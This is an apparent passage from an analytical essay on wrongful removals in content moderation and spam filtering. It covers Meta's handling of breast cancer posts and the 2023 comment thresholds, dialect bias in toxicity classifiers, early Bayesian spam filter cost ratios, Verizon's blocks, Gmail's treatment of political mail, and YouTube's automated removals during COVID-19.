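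The Board also asked Meta to let people appeal to a human when software removed their posts for nudity. Meta assessed whether this was feasible and declined. In *Breast Self Exam* (2024), the Board overturned another removal of permitted breast cancer content and repeated that Meta needed to carry out the Board's recommendations in full to reduce such errors. An error that recurs after someone has pointed out a remedy is better evidence that a system gives wrong removals too little weight than a single mistake is. It is still not conclusive, because human appeals take reviewers away from other work and the Board's cases are not a random sample of Meta's removals.

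### When the standard is the law

The breast cancer removal was wrong by Facebook's own rules. Many critics instead judge removals by the law, which usually permits much more than platforms do. The Future of Free Speech applied this standard to comments on some of the largest news and political pages in France, Germany and Sweden, ten on Facebook and ten on YouTube in each country. Software recorded the comments every eight to ten minutes for two weeks in each country in June and July 2023 to show which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared. Experts in each country's law then judged whether the missing comments were legal, using samples of 1,000 per platform in France and Germany and all of the roughly 800 per platform in Sweden.

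Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the missing comments were legal. The lowest figure was for French YouTube channels and the highest for German Facebook pages. But a legal comment can still be spam that nobody wants to read. The Swedish Facebook sample shows how much the share of "wrong" deletions depends on the standard:

| What a moderator may delete | Share of deletions that count as wrong |
|---|---|
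| Illegal comments only | 94.6% |
| Illegal comments and spam | 65.1% |
| Illegal comments, spam, hate speech and personal attacks | 62.4% |

Even 62.4% may be far too high, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The coders also couldn't see what a missing comment had replied to, so a reply that looked harmless may have been part of a quarrel.

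The share of missing comments that expressed an opinion without abuse or advertising ranged from 56% to 83%. This share is more relevant to over-enforcement than the share that was legal, since deleting someone's view of a politician usually does more harm than deleting an advertisement for love spells. The Future of Free Speech suggests that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal content. Its study cannot establish this, because the experts judged only comments that had disappeared, and nobody counted the illegal ones that stayed up.

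The think tank also suggests that Germany's high figures may reflect a law that threatened to fine platforms for leaving up illegal content, but it warns against comparing the countries. In France, the police killing of a 17-year-old during the two weeks set off a bitter argument that may have produced more illegal comments than usual. In Sweden, several large news outlets had closed their YouTube comments, so smaller and sometimes more partisan channels took their place in the sample.

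### Averages that hide a group

A system's average error rate can be tolerable even when the rate for some users is not. The system in the earlier example wrongly removes 9,900 of 990,000 legitimate posts, or 1%. Suppose speakers of one dialect write 19,800 of the legitimate posts and lose 3,960 of them, while everyone else loses 5,940 of the remaining 970,200. The average is still 1%, but the rate is 20% for the dialect's speakers and 0.6% for everyone else. Fixed rules can concentrate errors as classifiers do. In Northern Ireland, for example, a check of travel records wrongly stopped parents' child benefit.

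Using the same threshold for everyone doesn't prevent this. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.8 or more. If the scores are calibrated, it is treating a wrong removal as four times as bad as a miss. Now suppose only 40% of posts in the dialect that score 0.8 are bad. For those posts, the platform is treating a wrong removal as two-thirds as bad as a miss. It is giving the group's wrong removals a sixth of the weight it gives everyone else's, although nobody chose this and the rule looks neutral.

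Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many more posts a platform would remove, because that depends on the score at which it removes posts.

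Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training examples. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019), as summarised in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that features of African American English were correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or came from people who identified as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. An operator who checks removals against labels from annotators who weren't told the dialect may therefore count some wrong removals as correct and underestimate the gap between groups.

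Commercial services have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements about minority groups, Google's Natural Language service wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements. It did much worse on some groups. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185.

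Hartmann and colleagues also compared scores after changing only the word for the group, because statements about one group might be harder to judge than statements about another. Sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". That difference is enough to push many harmless posts over a threshold, and only Perspective gave its customers real guidance on where to set one. The tests used English text and date from 2024, and the services may have changed since.

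Google is now retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that read a written policy, but these newer models don't reliably solve the problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight of them on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, which the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The models' agreement with those judgements ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. This is partly because its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, but a platform that deleted everything WildGuard flagged would remove all of these posts, giving them no weight.

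When Chance and Chang rewrote the policy to tell ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed slurs broke no rule, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for abusive ones. The change helped, but much of its effect was like raising the threshold, which saves legitimate posts and also lets more abuse through.

The May 2021 crisis shows how such differences can arise across a moderation operation. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined individual cases and analysed internal data. It found more wrong removals per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and no sign that anyone at Meta intended this. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know it. On the busiest days, cases rose as much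 as tenfold. A worker at a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade and blocked #AlAqsa, which hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

BSR gives strong evidence of what caused the unequal treatment but weak evidence of how large it was. It published no error rates, and it measured wrong removals per user, not as a share of legitimate posts. It also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Some of the difference could therefore come from how much people posted, or how often they wrote about banned groups. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, said it was assessing another six, and declined one.

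The lack of a Hebrew classifier also meant that more violating Hebrew posts stayed up. A platform that compared only wrong removals could have concluded that it was treating Hebrew speakers well. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, found the same problem when they tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. A system may flag very little in a language it handles poorly, so the language it serves worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly.

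## Spam filters and reversible removal

People who built early spam filters usually treated removing a legitimate message as much worse than missing spam. Spam takes a second or two to delete, while a lost message might be a job offer. Spam researchers also noticed that how much worse a wrong removal is depends on what the filter does with the mail it catches.

### A ratio of 999 to 1

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, described a naive Bayes filter that learned from mail its user had already sorted. It treated each word or other feature of a message as separate evidence and combined the evidence into a probability that the message was spam. The features included phrases such as "be over 21" and the time the message arrived, since most junk went out at night. The filter classed a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was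 above 99.9%, because losing good mail seemed far worse than letting junk through.

Sahami and colleagues did not say how much worse. Two years later, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, worked out the ratio that the threshold implies. They used λ for how many times worse a wrong removal is than a miss, which is the inverse of *R*. The threshold *W*/(*W* + *M*) then becomes λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.999 when λ is 999. At that threshold, the filter treats losing one good message as equally bad as admitting 999 spam messages.

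The filter made more wrong removals than its threshold of 0.999 implied. Sahami and colleagues trained it on a year of one user's mail and tested it on the 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged three of the 177 good ones, so three of its 39 removals were wrong. If its scores had been calibrated, fewer than one in a thousand would have been wrong. Naive Bayes tends to produce extreme scores because it counts related words as independent evidence, and Sahami and colleagues doubted that its probabilities were accurate. They still thought the filter was ready for use. Of the three good messages it flagged, one was spam that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories that didn't matter much to the user.

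### The total cost ratio

Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which compares the cost of having no filter with the cost of using one:

total cost ratio = spam received / (λ × good messages blocked + spam let through).

A total cost ratio below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter. Suppose 100 pieces of spam arrive, and a filter stops 90 of them but blocks one good message. If λ is 1, the ratio is 100/(1 + 10), or about 9.1. If λ is 9, it is 100/(9 + 10), or about 5.3. If λ is 999, it is 100/(999 + 10), or about 0.1, so the filter does about ten times as much harm as the spam would have.

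By this measure, with λ at 999, the filter in Sahami's one-week test scores 0.015, which would make it about 67 times worse than no filter. It is much more plausible that the three lost messages were not each as bad as 999 pieces of spam. A single λ gives every good message the same value, but the good messages that look most like spam are often ones the user would hardly miss.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a similar filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With λ at 999, it beat having no filter at only one of the vocabulary sizes they tried. At that size, 300 words, it caught about 64% of the spam and blocked no good mail. Another version caught 74% of the spam but scored only 0.23, even though its precision implies that it blocked just two good messages. They concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use if it deleted the messages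 it caught.

When λ is 999, even the perfect result on good mail is weak evidence that the filter is safe. A filter that wrongly blocks one good message in a thousand has about a 9% chance of blocking none of the 2,412 in the test. On average it would block 2.4, which at this λ is about five times as bad as letting through all 481 spam messages. The more heavily a designer weights wrong removals, the more legitimate mail they have to test before trusting the filter.

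### Wrong removals as bugs

The programmer Paul Graham helped to popularise this kind of filter. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) said that for most users, losing a legitimate email was "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam. His filter removed messages that scored above 0.9, which corresponds to a λ of 9, but the threshold hardly mattered because few messages scored in the middle of the range. He also protected legitimate mail by counting every appearance of a word in legitimate messages twice when calculating how suspicious that word was.

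Graham (2003) went further in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, arguing that wrong removals are so much worse than misses that "you should treat them as a different kind of error". This was mostly advice on how to improve a filter. Graham wanted engineers to optimise the share of spam caught, but to treat each wrong removal as a bug to trace and fix. Taken literally, the advice would rule out using any cost ratio, because no amount of spam could outweigh one lost message. It would also rule out any filter that ever makes a mistake, including the one Graham ran.

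Graham found five wrong removals among about 7,740 legitimate messages. One was an email from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The filter classified it as a scam because it counted each capitalised word as separate evidence, although writing in capitals is a single habit. Correcting that mistake could save similar messages without raising the threshold for everything else. This approach works well when one person can inspect every error. A platform with millions of wrong removals could inspect only a sample, and would first have to find the errors.

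### The cost depends on the action

A λ of 999 was meant for a filter that deletes mail. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues suggested much lower values for gentler actions. They suggested 9 for a filter that returns a suspicious message and asks the sender to repost it to a private address, to account for the sender's extra work. The sender would also have to answer a simple riddle, to keep out automatic replies. They suggested 1 for a filter that only flags the message and leaves it in the mailbox.

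They also tested the crude keyword rules that came with Microsoft's Outlook 2000. The rules had a total cost ratio of 1.84 for flagging messages, 0.93 for returning them to the sender and 0.02 for deleting them. They were therefore better than no filter for flagging, slightly worse for returning and far worse for deleting.

The expected harm of a wrong removal is the work of recovering the message, plus the harm of losing it multiplied by the chance that nobody recovers it. The table uses invented figures to show how the threshold moves. It assigns a harm of 999 to permanently losing a good message, and 1 each to admitting a piece of spam, finding a good message in a folder, and reading past a wrong label.

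| What the filter does | Chance that a good message is lost for good | Average cost of a wrong removal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels it in the inbox | 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Returns it to a sender who always resends it | 0% | 9 | 0.90 |
| Moves it to a spam folder that the user checks daily | 1% | About 11 | 0.92 |
| Moves it to a spam folder that the user rarely checks | 50% | About 500 | 0.998 |
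| Silently rejects or deletes it | 100% | 999 | 0.999 |

Silent rejection means that the mail server discards a message before it reaches the mailbox, without telling the sender or recipient. This is as bad for them as deletion, unless the operator keeps a copy. An ordinary rejection returns an error code, so the sender can find out and telephone instead. A spam folder gives the recipient a chance to notice the mistake, but the sender may never know that the message was filtered.

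The table slightly overstates the case for labels. A label leaves spam in the inbox, where the user still has to see and delete it, so labelling spam saves less effort than moving it to a folder. If a correct label prevents only half the harm of a miss, the threshold for labelling rises from 0.50 to about 0.67.

The two spam-folder rows differ only in how often the user checks the folder. Graham pointed out that people are more likely to ignore the folder when nearly everything in it is spam. As a filter improves, each remaining wrong removal is therefore more likely to be permanent. A provider that sees that users have stopped checking their spam folders has a reason to raise the threshold for filtering a message, even though the software still handles filtered messages the same way.

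Users also need to recover wrongly filtered messages in time. An invitation restored the day after the party is of little use, even though the provider's records would show a corrected error. A permanent account ban is harder to undo because it can also cut the user off from old mail. Similarly, an AI agent that moves files to a recoverable folder has more room for error than one that deletes them.

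Another safeguard is to let mail that is likely to be good bypass the classifier. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues assumed that users would add regular correspondents to an address book and that the filter would let through all mail from those people. They simulated this by keeping only the first five messages from each sender, which reduced one person's 1,182 saved messages to 618. Nearly half of that person's good mail would therefore have bypassed the filter, including most of the mail from friends and colleagues.

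### Filtering at large mail providers

These papers describe small filters from more than twenty years ago. Large providers now also check who sent a message and how recipients have responded to that sender. Since 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have set requirements for anyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts. A sender must prove that mail comes from the domain it names, encrypt it in transit and format it correctly. According to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail that fails these checks may go to the spam folder or bounce with a temporary or permanent failure code. A legitimate sender can therefore lose messages because of a badly configured server, regardless of their content.

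Google also tracks how often users report a sender's mail as spam. It shows senders their own rate on a dashboard, and those with a rate above 0.3% lose access to its help with delivery problems. The rate mainly measures spam that the filter missed, since users are complaining about mail they saw. Senders can't learn from it how many wanted messages Gmail hid. A low rate could mean that users want the mail, or that Gmail already put it in their spam folders, where people seldom report it.

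Published error rates would help only if providers counted the same things. An archived post on a Microsoft blog, *Rethinking the term "false positive SLA"*, admitted that the spam-filtering industry was known for "playing fast and loose with definitions". (An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a supplier's promise about performance.) If a provider counted only the mistakes customers reported, its error rate would be lowest where customers could not notice them.

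### Verizon's blocks and Facebook's fault

On 22 December 2004, Verizon, an American internet provider with about four million customers, installed central filters that refused mail from many large European providers, according to *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005) by the digital rights group EDRi. Some European providers persuaded Verizon to exempt their servers, but people who ran their own mail servers did not have that option. When customers complained, Verizon's official response was to tell them to telephone if the matter was really important, according to Techdirt's *Verizon Discovers The Cost Of Being Too Aggressive In Blocking Spam* (2006).

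The filters blocked mail by ranges of internet addresses, regardless of content. Graham had warned about this kind of error two years earlier. A blocklist loses mail from anyone who "chose the wrong ISP", so it is likely to lose more important messages than a filter that reads the text, which mostly loses good mail that resembles spam. Its losses are also concentrated on the same people, so a customer with family in Germany might lose every email from home.

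In April 2006 Verizon proposed to settle two class-action lawsuits over its spam blocking. Under the terms reported in Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking*, customers who had missed legitimate mail from Asia between October 2004 and May 2005 could claim $3.50 a month, up to $28, and those who had missed mail from Europe starting in December 2004 could claim up to $21. The seven people who brought the suits would get $1,000 each and their lawyers $1.4 million. Verizon also agreed to change its blocking so that more legitimate mail would get through.

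The settlement's $3.50 a month was negotiated, so it does not show how many messages Verizon blocked or what they were worth, and no court found Verizon at fault. Michael Boni, a lawyer for the customers, believed that Verizon's servers could not cope with the extra mail before the holidays, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus* (2006). If he was right, Verizon saved server capacity by blocking mail its customers wanted. The case is still good evidence of over-enforcement, because Verizon's promise to let more mail through suggests that it had gentler ways to fight spam.

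Facebook's fault was shorter and easier to undo. On 17 March 2020, users noticed that the site was removing links to reputable news stories about COVID-19 as spam. Facebook had just begun sending its contract moderators home, and some observers suspected that software left without supervision was to blame. Guy Rosen, who ran the company's safety work, denied any connection and blamed a fault in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites. He soon announced that Facebook had restored the posts, which covered many subjects besides the virus.

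Facebook could restore the posts because it had kept them and because thousands of people were complaining in public. A fault that hid a few hundred posts in a less common language might have lasted much longer. Even with the posts restored, people looking for news about a new epidemic had gone hours without them. Rosen described the incident as a malfunction, so it is weak evidence of how Facebook weighed wrong removals against missed spam. But it shows that an anti-spam system can suppress news without anyone deciding to moderate news.

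### Gmail and political mail

The longest dispute over spam filtering concerns American campaign emails, and much of it stems from one experiment. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues created 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up to the mailing lists of 236 candidates in the 2020 elections. They collected 318,108 emails over five months. For the main comparison, they left 22 accounts on each service untouched.

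Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats. Republican campaigns lost a larger share of their mail on Outlook than on Gmail, but Gmail became the target because of the gap between the parties.

Iqbal and colleagues then compared emails that were alike in length, punctuation, links and other such features, and separately compared emails on similar topics. The gap on Gmail stayed above 40 points, so obvious differences in the text are unlikely to explain all of it. But the researchers could not match campaigns on how earlier recipients had reacted to their mail or how they had gathered their addresses, both of which could affect a sender's reputation. The experiment found unequal results but cannot show that anyone at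 Google intended them.

The 67.6% figure is not a false positive rate either. The filtered mail was legitimate in the sense that the accounts had subscribed to every list, but Google defines spam as mail the user does not want, and nobody was reading these accounts. The accounts were also unlike those of most real people, few of whom subscribe to 236 campaigns from both parties.

The researchers also tested how easily a user could correct the filters. On some accounts, they moved all the political mail out of the spam folder every five days. After five rounds, Gmail was sending only 5.3% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones to spam. On Outlook, the same steps lowered the spam rate by only 5 percentage points for Democratic emails and 8.3 for Republican ones. Gmail's decisions were much easier to reverse, at least for a user who moved the messages out of spam. Reading the messages without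 moving them made almost no difference to the spam rates.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022 and cited the experiment. Goldman (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* that the researchers had objected to the RNC's reading of their work. Goldman, a critic of the lawsuit, thinks Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam. The RNC replied that its complaint rate was within Google's suggested limits. It also said that the mass filtering stopped after it sued, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish why the filtering stopped.

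A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in January 2026. It held that Google did not owe the RNC the duties of a common carrier, such as a railway, and that the RNC could not sue for discrimination because it was not a Gmail user. It also worried that a legal duty of care towards senders would discourage useful spam filtering. These reasons do not settle whether the filter was biased, but they leave senders with little legal means of making Google take the harm from lost mail into account. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, had already dismissed a related Republican complaint.

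In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relied on press reports and public comments and reported no new tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that the letter did not announce an investigation. TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters* quoted Google's reply that its filters "apply equally" whatever the sender's ideology. That reply does not contradict the 2022 experiment, because filters that apply the same rules to every sender can still affect some senders more than others.

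*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a newer study, by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, of emails that linked to WinRed, the Republicans' donation site. First-time donations fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025, when Google stopped using an outside blocklist that was wrongly flagging the emails. They fell 83% on Outlook alone in an earlier period. Ellis and Powell put the total loss at 142,126 first-time donations and $117 million. That is over $800 per missing donation, which seems high for a first gift, so the dollar figure deserves more caution than the fall in donations. The faulty blocklist also suggests a more ordinary cause than political bias at Google, and one that could affect any sender.

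A Google programme due to start on 8 September 2026 will let political committees deliver mail to personal Gmail inboxes if they verify their identity and meet its security rules, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. They must also keep spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days. Sources disagree about how far the programme protects campaign mail from filtering. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, says that members avoid the usual filtering unless Google suspends them. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, writing for a company that sells campaign software, says that the programme neither bypasses the filters nor guarantees a place in the inbox.

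Google is accepting more unwanted political mail to lose less of the political mail that users want. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that users would be "flooded with unwanted political spam". A campaign that sends a million messages can stay within the limit with 2,999 complaints, and many people delete unwanted mail without reporting it. Recipients can block the sender or unsubscribe, so these misses are fairly easy to correct. Campaigns had the lawyers and political allies to press for such a change, but a small charity whose newsletter goes to spam has neither.

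## Deliberate over-removal in emergencies

In emergencies, some platforms have made the opposite choice to Google's on campaign mail and removed more posts, knowing that some of them would be legitimate. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Some misses do grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. In a crisis, a platform has too few reviewers to check the doubtful posts.
3. A platform can restore a post that it removed by mistake.
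4. It should therefore lower its removal threshold until the crisis passes.

The removal formula gives a miss more weight when the harm is grave, and a wrong removal less weight when the post is easy to restore. A shortage of reviewers closes the review band, which usually matters most. In the earlier example, it lowered the threshold for automatic removal from 0.8 to 0.1. If reviewers were available, doubling the weight of a miss would leave that threshold at 0.8, because doubtful posts would still go to a person who would catch the bad ones. It would lower only the bottom of the review band, from about 0.022 to 0.011. Without reviewers, the doubling would lower the removal threshold from 0.1 to about 0.05.

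When missed posts do more harm in an emergency, that is mainly a reason to review more posts, as long as reviewers are available. It becomes a reason to delete more posts automatically when there are too few reviewers, or when a post would do much of its harm while waiting for review. The argument for deleting more posts also assumes that the emergency doesn't make wrong removals more harmful.

### YouTube without its reviewers

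In March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices, YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review. In the announcement, reproduced in Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*, YouTube warned creators that appeals would take longer and that they might lose videos that broke no rules.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) later described this as a choice. The company could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more bad videos up. Instead it used software to "cast a wider net", knowing that this would catch some legitimate videos. According to Tubefilter (2020), Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that machines could not be as precise as people and that the company had decided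 to err towards removal.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020. The table compares that quarter with the previous quarter. Removal totals come from Tubefilter, appeals from MyJoyOnline, and reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter number of successful appeals is calculated from YouTube's 25% reversal rate.

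| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 times |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | 2.0 times |
| Successful appeals | About 41,000 (25%) | About 161,000 (50%) | 3.9 times |
| Failed appeals | About 124,000 | About 164,000 | 1.3 times |

Removals nearly doubled, while successful appeals nearly quadrupled. If creators were equally likely to appeal a wrong removal in both quarters, wrong removals also nearly quadrupled. The increase in wrong removals may have been larger, because YouTube gave fewer penalties for videos that software removed, so creators had less reason to appeal. It may have been smaller if the staff who heard appeals became more lenient.

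Probably between 1.4% and 50% of the removals were wrong, but the published data don't show where in that range the true figure falls. The minimum is the 161,000 videos that were reinstated, which were 1.4% of removals. The 50% reversal rate covers only videos that creators appealed. If those had been typical of all removals, about 5.7 million removals would have been wrong, but people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

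The number of removals is a poor guide to over-enforcement. YouTube had already removed 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Axios' *YouTube says its new hate speech policies are working* (2019). That total was itself unusual, since YouTube said it was partly clearing out old material that earlier rules had allowed. Google's *Transparency Center* reports over 20.7 million removals in the second half of 2025, or about 10.4 million a quarter, close to the emergency level. The reversal rate has changed much more. For one later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements, about 15%, although some of those reinstatements may belong to appeals from the quarter before.

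The loss of the review band explains most of this pattern. In normal times, YouTube's reviewers find each quarter that millions of software-flagged videos break no rule. Suppose 1,000 videos fall in the review band and 400 of them are bad. Accurate reviewers remove the 400 and leave 600 up. Without reviewers, removing the whole band adds 600 wrong removals, and leaving it up adds 400 misses. Removing the band does less harm if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong removal. YouTube could therefore have weighed the two errors exactly as it did before the pandemic and still made many more wrong removals.

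YouTube said it deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and that removals of suspected material in these areas more than tripled. According to TheWrap's figures, extremism removals rose 3.5 times, from about 260,000 to 921,000, but child-safety removals only doubled. YouTube's claim therefore fits extremism better than the two areas combined, unless it was counting removals by the violation its software suspected rather than the final reason for removal.

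The argument from grave harm is most persuasive in these areas, but they also include much milder material. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 3.8 million of the removals were for child safety, a category that YouTube said included dares and other innocently posted videos that might endanger children. Another 3.2 million were for spam, which seldom does irreversible harm. Axios also reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. That could mean that the software removed dangerous videos before anyone saw them, or that it removed many videos that hardly anyone would have watched.

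YouTube did more than many operators to make its mistakes reversible. When it removed videos without human review, it generally didn't issue strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. But creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so about 11 million went unchallenged. If only 5% of those were wrong, about 550,000 mistakes went uncorrected, more than three times the number that YouTube reversed.

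The emergency measure was temporary. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a September 2020 Financial Times story reporting that YouTube had gone back to using more human moderators. YouTube had broadened its removals because it was short of reviewers, so their return was an obvious time to narrow them.

### The same shortage at Facebook

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and relied more on software, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). But its removals fell in some of the most serious areas. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that Facebook acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second. Rosen blamed the shortage of reviewers for this drop and for a fall in action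 on child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram, according to The Next Web (2020).

The shortage can't explain the whole decline in suicide and self-injury removals. Facebook had acted on 5 million pieces of this content in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came before April, and reviewers were at home for only the last weeks of March. Still, Facebook's experience supports YouTube's claim that doing nothing had a downside, because a platform that depends on people to judge sensitive posts will miss more of them when those people are absent.

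Facebook's users also had less chance to get mistakes corrected, because the company offered almost no appeals that quarter. Restoring a wrongly removed post takes a reviewer's time, so the shortage of reviewers that justifies removing more posts also makes mistakes harder to reverse. YouTube avoided part of this problem by moving staff to appeals, so those staff were not checking videos before removal.

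YouTube's two options also left out a compromise, which is to reserve human review for the most sensitive content. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) says that the company was doing this with its reduced review capacity, for content such as suicide, self-injury and child nudity. This approach keeps human review where both kinds of mistake are worst, and accepts more misses, more wrong removals or both elsewhere.

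### Meta's lower threshold for comments

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Meta responded by lowering the score thresholds for hiding comments on Instagram and for automatically removing graphic videos and some other kinds of post. Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) describes a separate change to the threshold at which Meta stopped recommending a post to other users.

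The best-known percentages, which concern hiding comments, come from a Wall Street Journal story by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). According to Ynetnews' summary of it, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta normally hid a comment when its software rated it at least 80% likely to be offensive. After comments surged in the Middle East, Meta cut the threshold to 40%. It was satisfied with the results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so it cut the threshold there to 25%.

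If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 80% would imply that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing an offensive one. At 40% it would be two-thirds as bad, and at 25% one-third as bad. Lowering the threshold to 40% would therefore have cut the relative weight of wrongly hiding a comment to a sixth of its original value, and lowering it to 25% would have cut it to a twelfth. Three in four comments scoring exactly 25% would be harmless.

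Hiding a comment is milder than deleting it, so a lower threshold is easier to justify. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* describes hidden comments as moved to the bottom of the list, where readers had to click to see them. But a hidden comment may also be less likely to be restored, because people who don't know that Instagram has hidden their comment have no reason to complain. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) tested Instagram's moderation with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. Part of its main finding, as quoted by Werdmuller (2024), was that Instagram hid comments without notification.

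Meta's spokesperson said that Palestinian users were posting more comments that broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further to get the same results as elsewhere. This is a weak reason if the scores are calibrated, because a population that posts more offensive comments will already have more comments above any given threshold. With a lower threshold for Palestinians, the system hides a comment with a 30% chance of being offensive if a Palestinian wrote it but leaves it up if an Israeli did. That could be right if each offensive comment from the Palestinian territories did more harm, but Meta's stated reason was the number of such comments.

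A better defence is that the scores were probably no longer calibrated. Suppose the classifier was trained on peacetime comments and the odds of a comment being offensive then rose tenfold. Adjusted for the new base rate, a raw score of 25% would mean a 77% chance that the comment was offensive, which is close to the old threshold. Meta could then have cut the threshold to 25% without giving less weight to wrong decisions.

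That calculation assumes that offensive and harmless comments each looked the same as before, which is doubtful in a war. Many more people were posting flags and slogans, and the classifier may have associated these with hostility. The Intercept saw hidden comments containing only emojis, including one of just three Palestinian flags. Meta said it hid the flag only in offensive contexts. Arabic classifiers were also probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, as BSR had warned the year before, so their scores could have been too high or too low.

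Meta could have tested the lower threshold by having people check a random sample of comments that scored between 25% and 40%. Lowering the threshold was reasonable if most were hateful, but if three-quarters were harmless, Meta was hiding a lot of ordinary speech. The campaign group Human Rights Watch notes that Meta does not publish error rates for its automated moderation.

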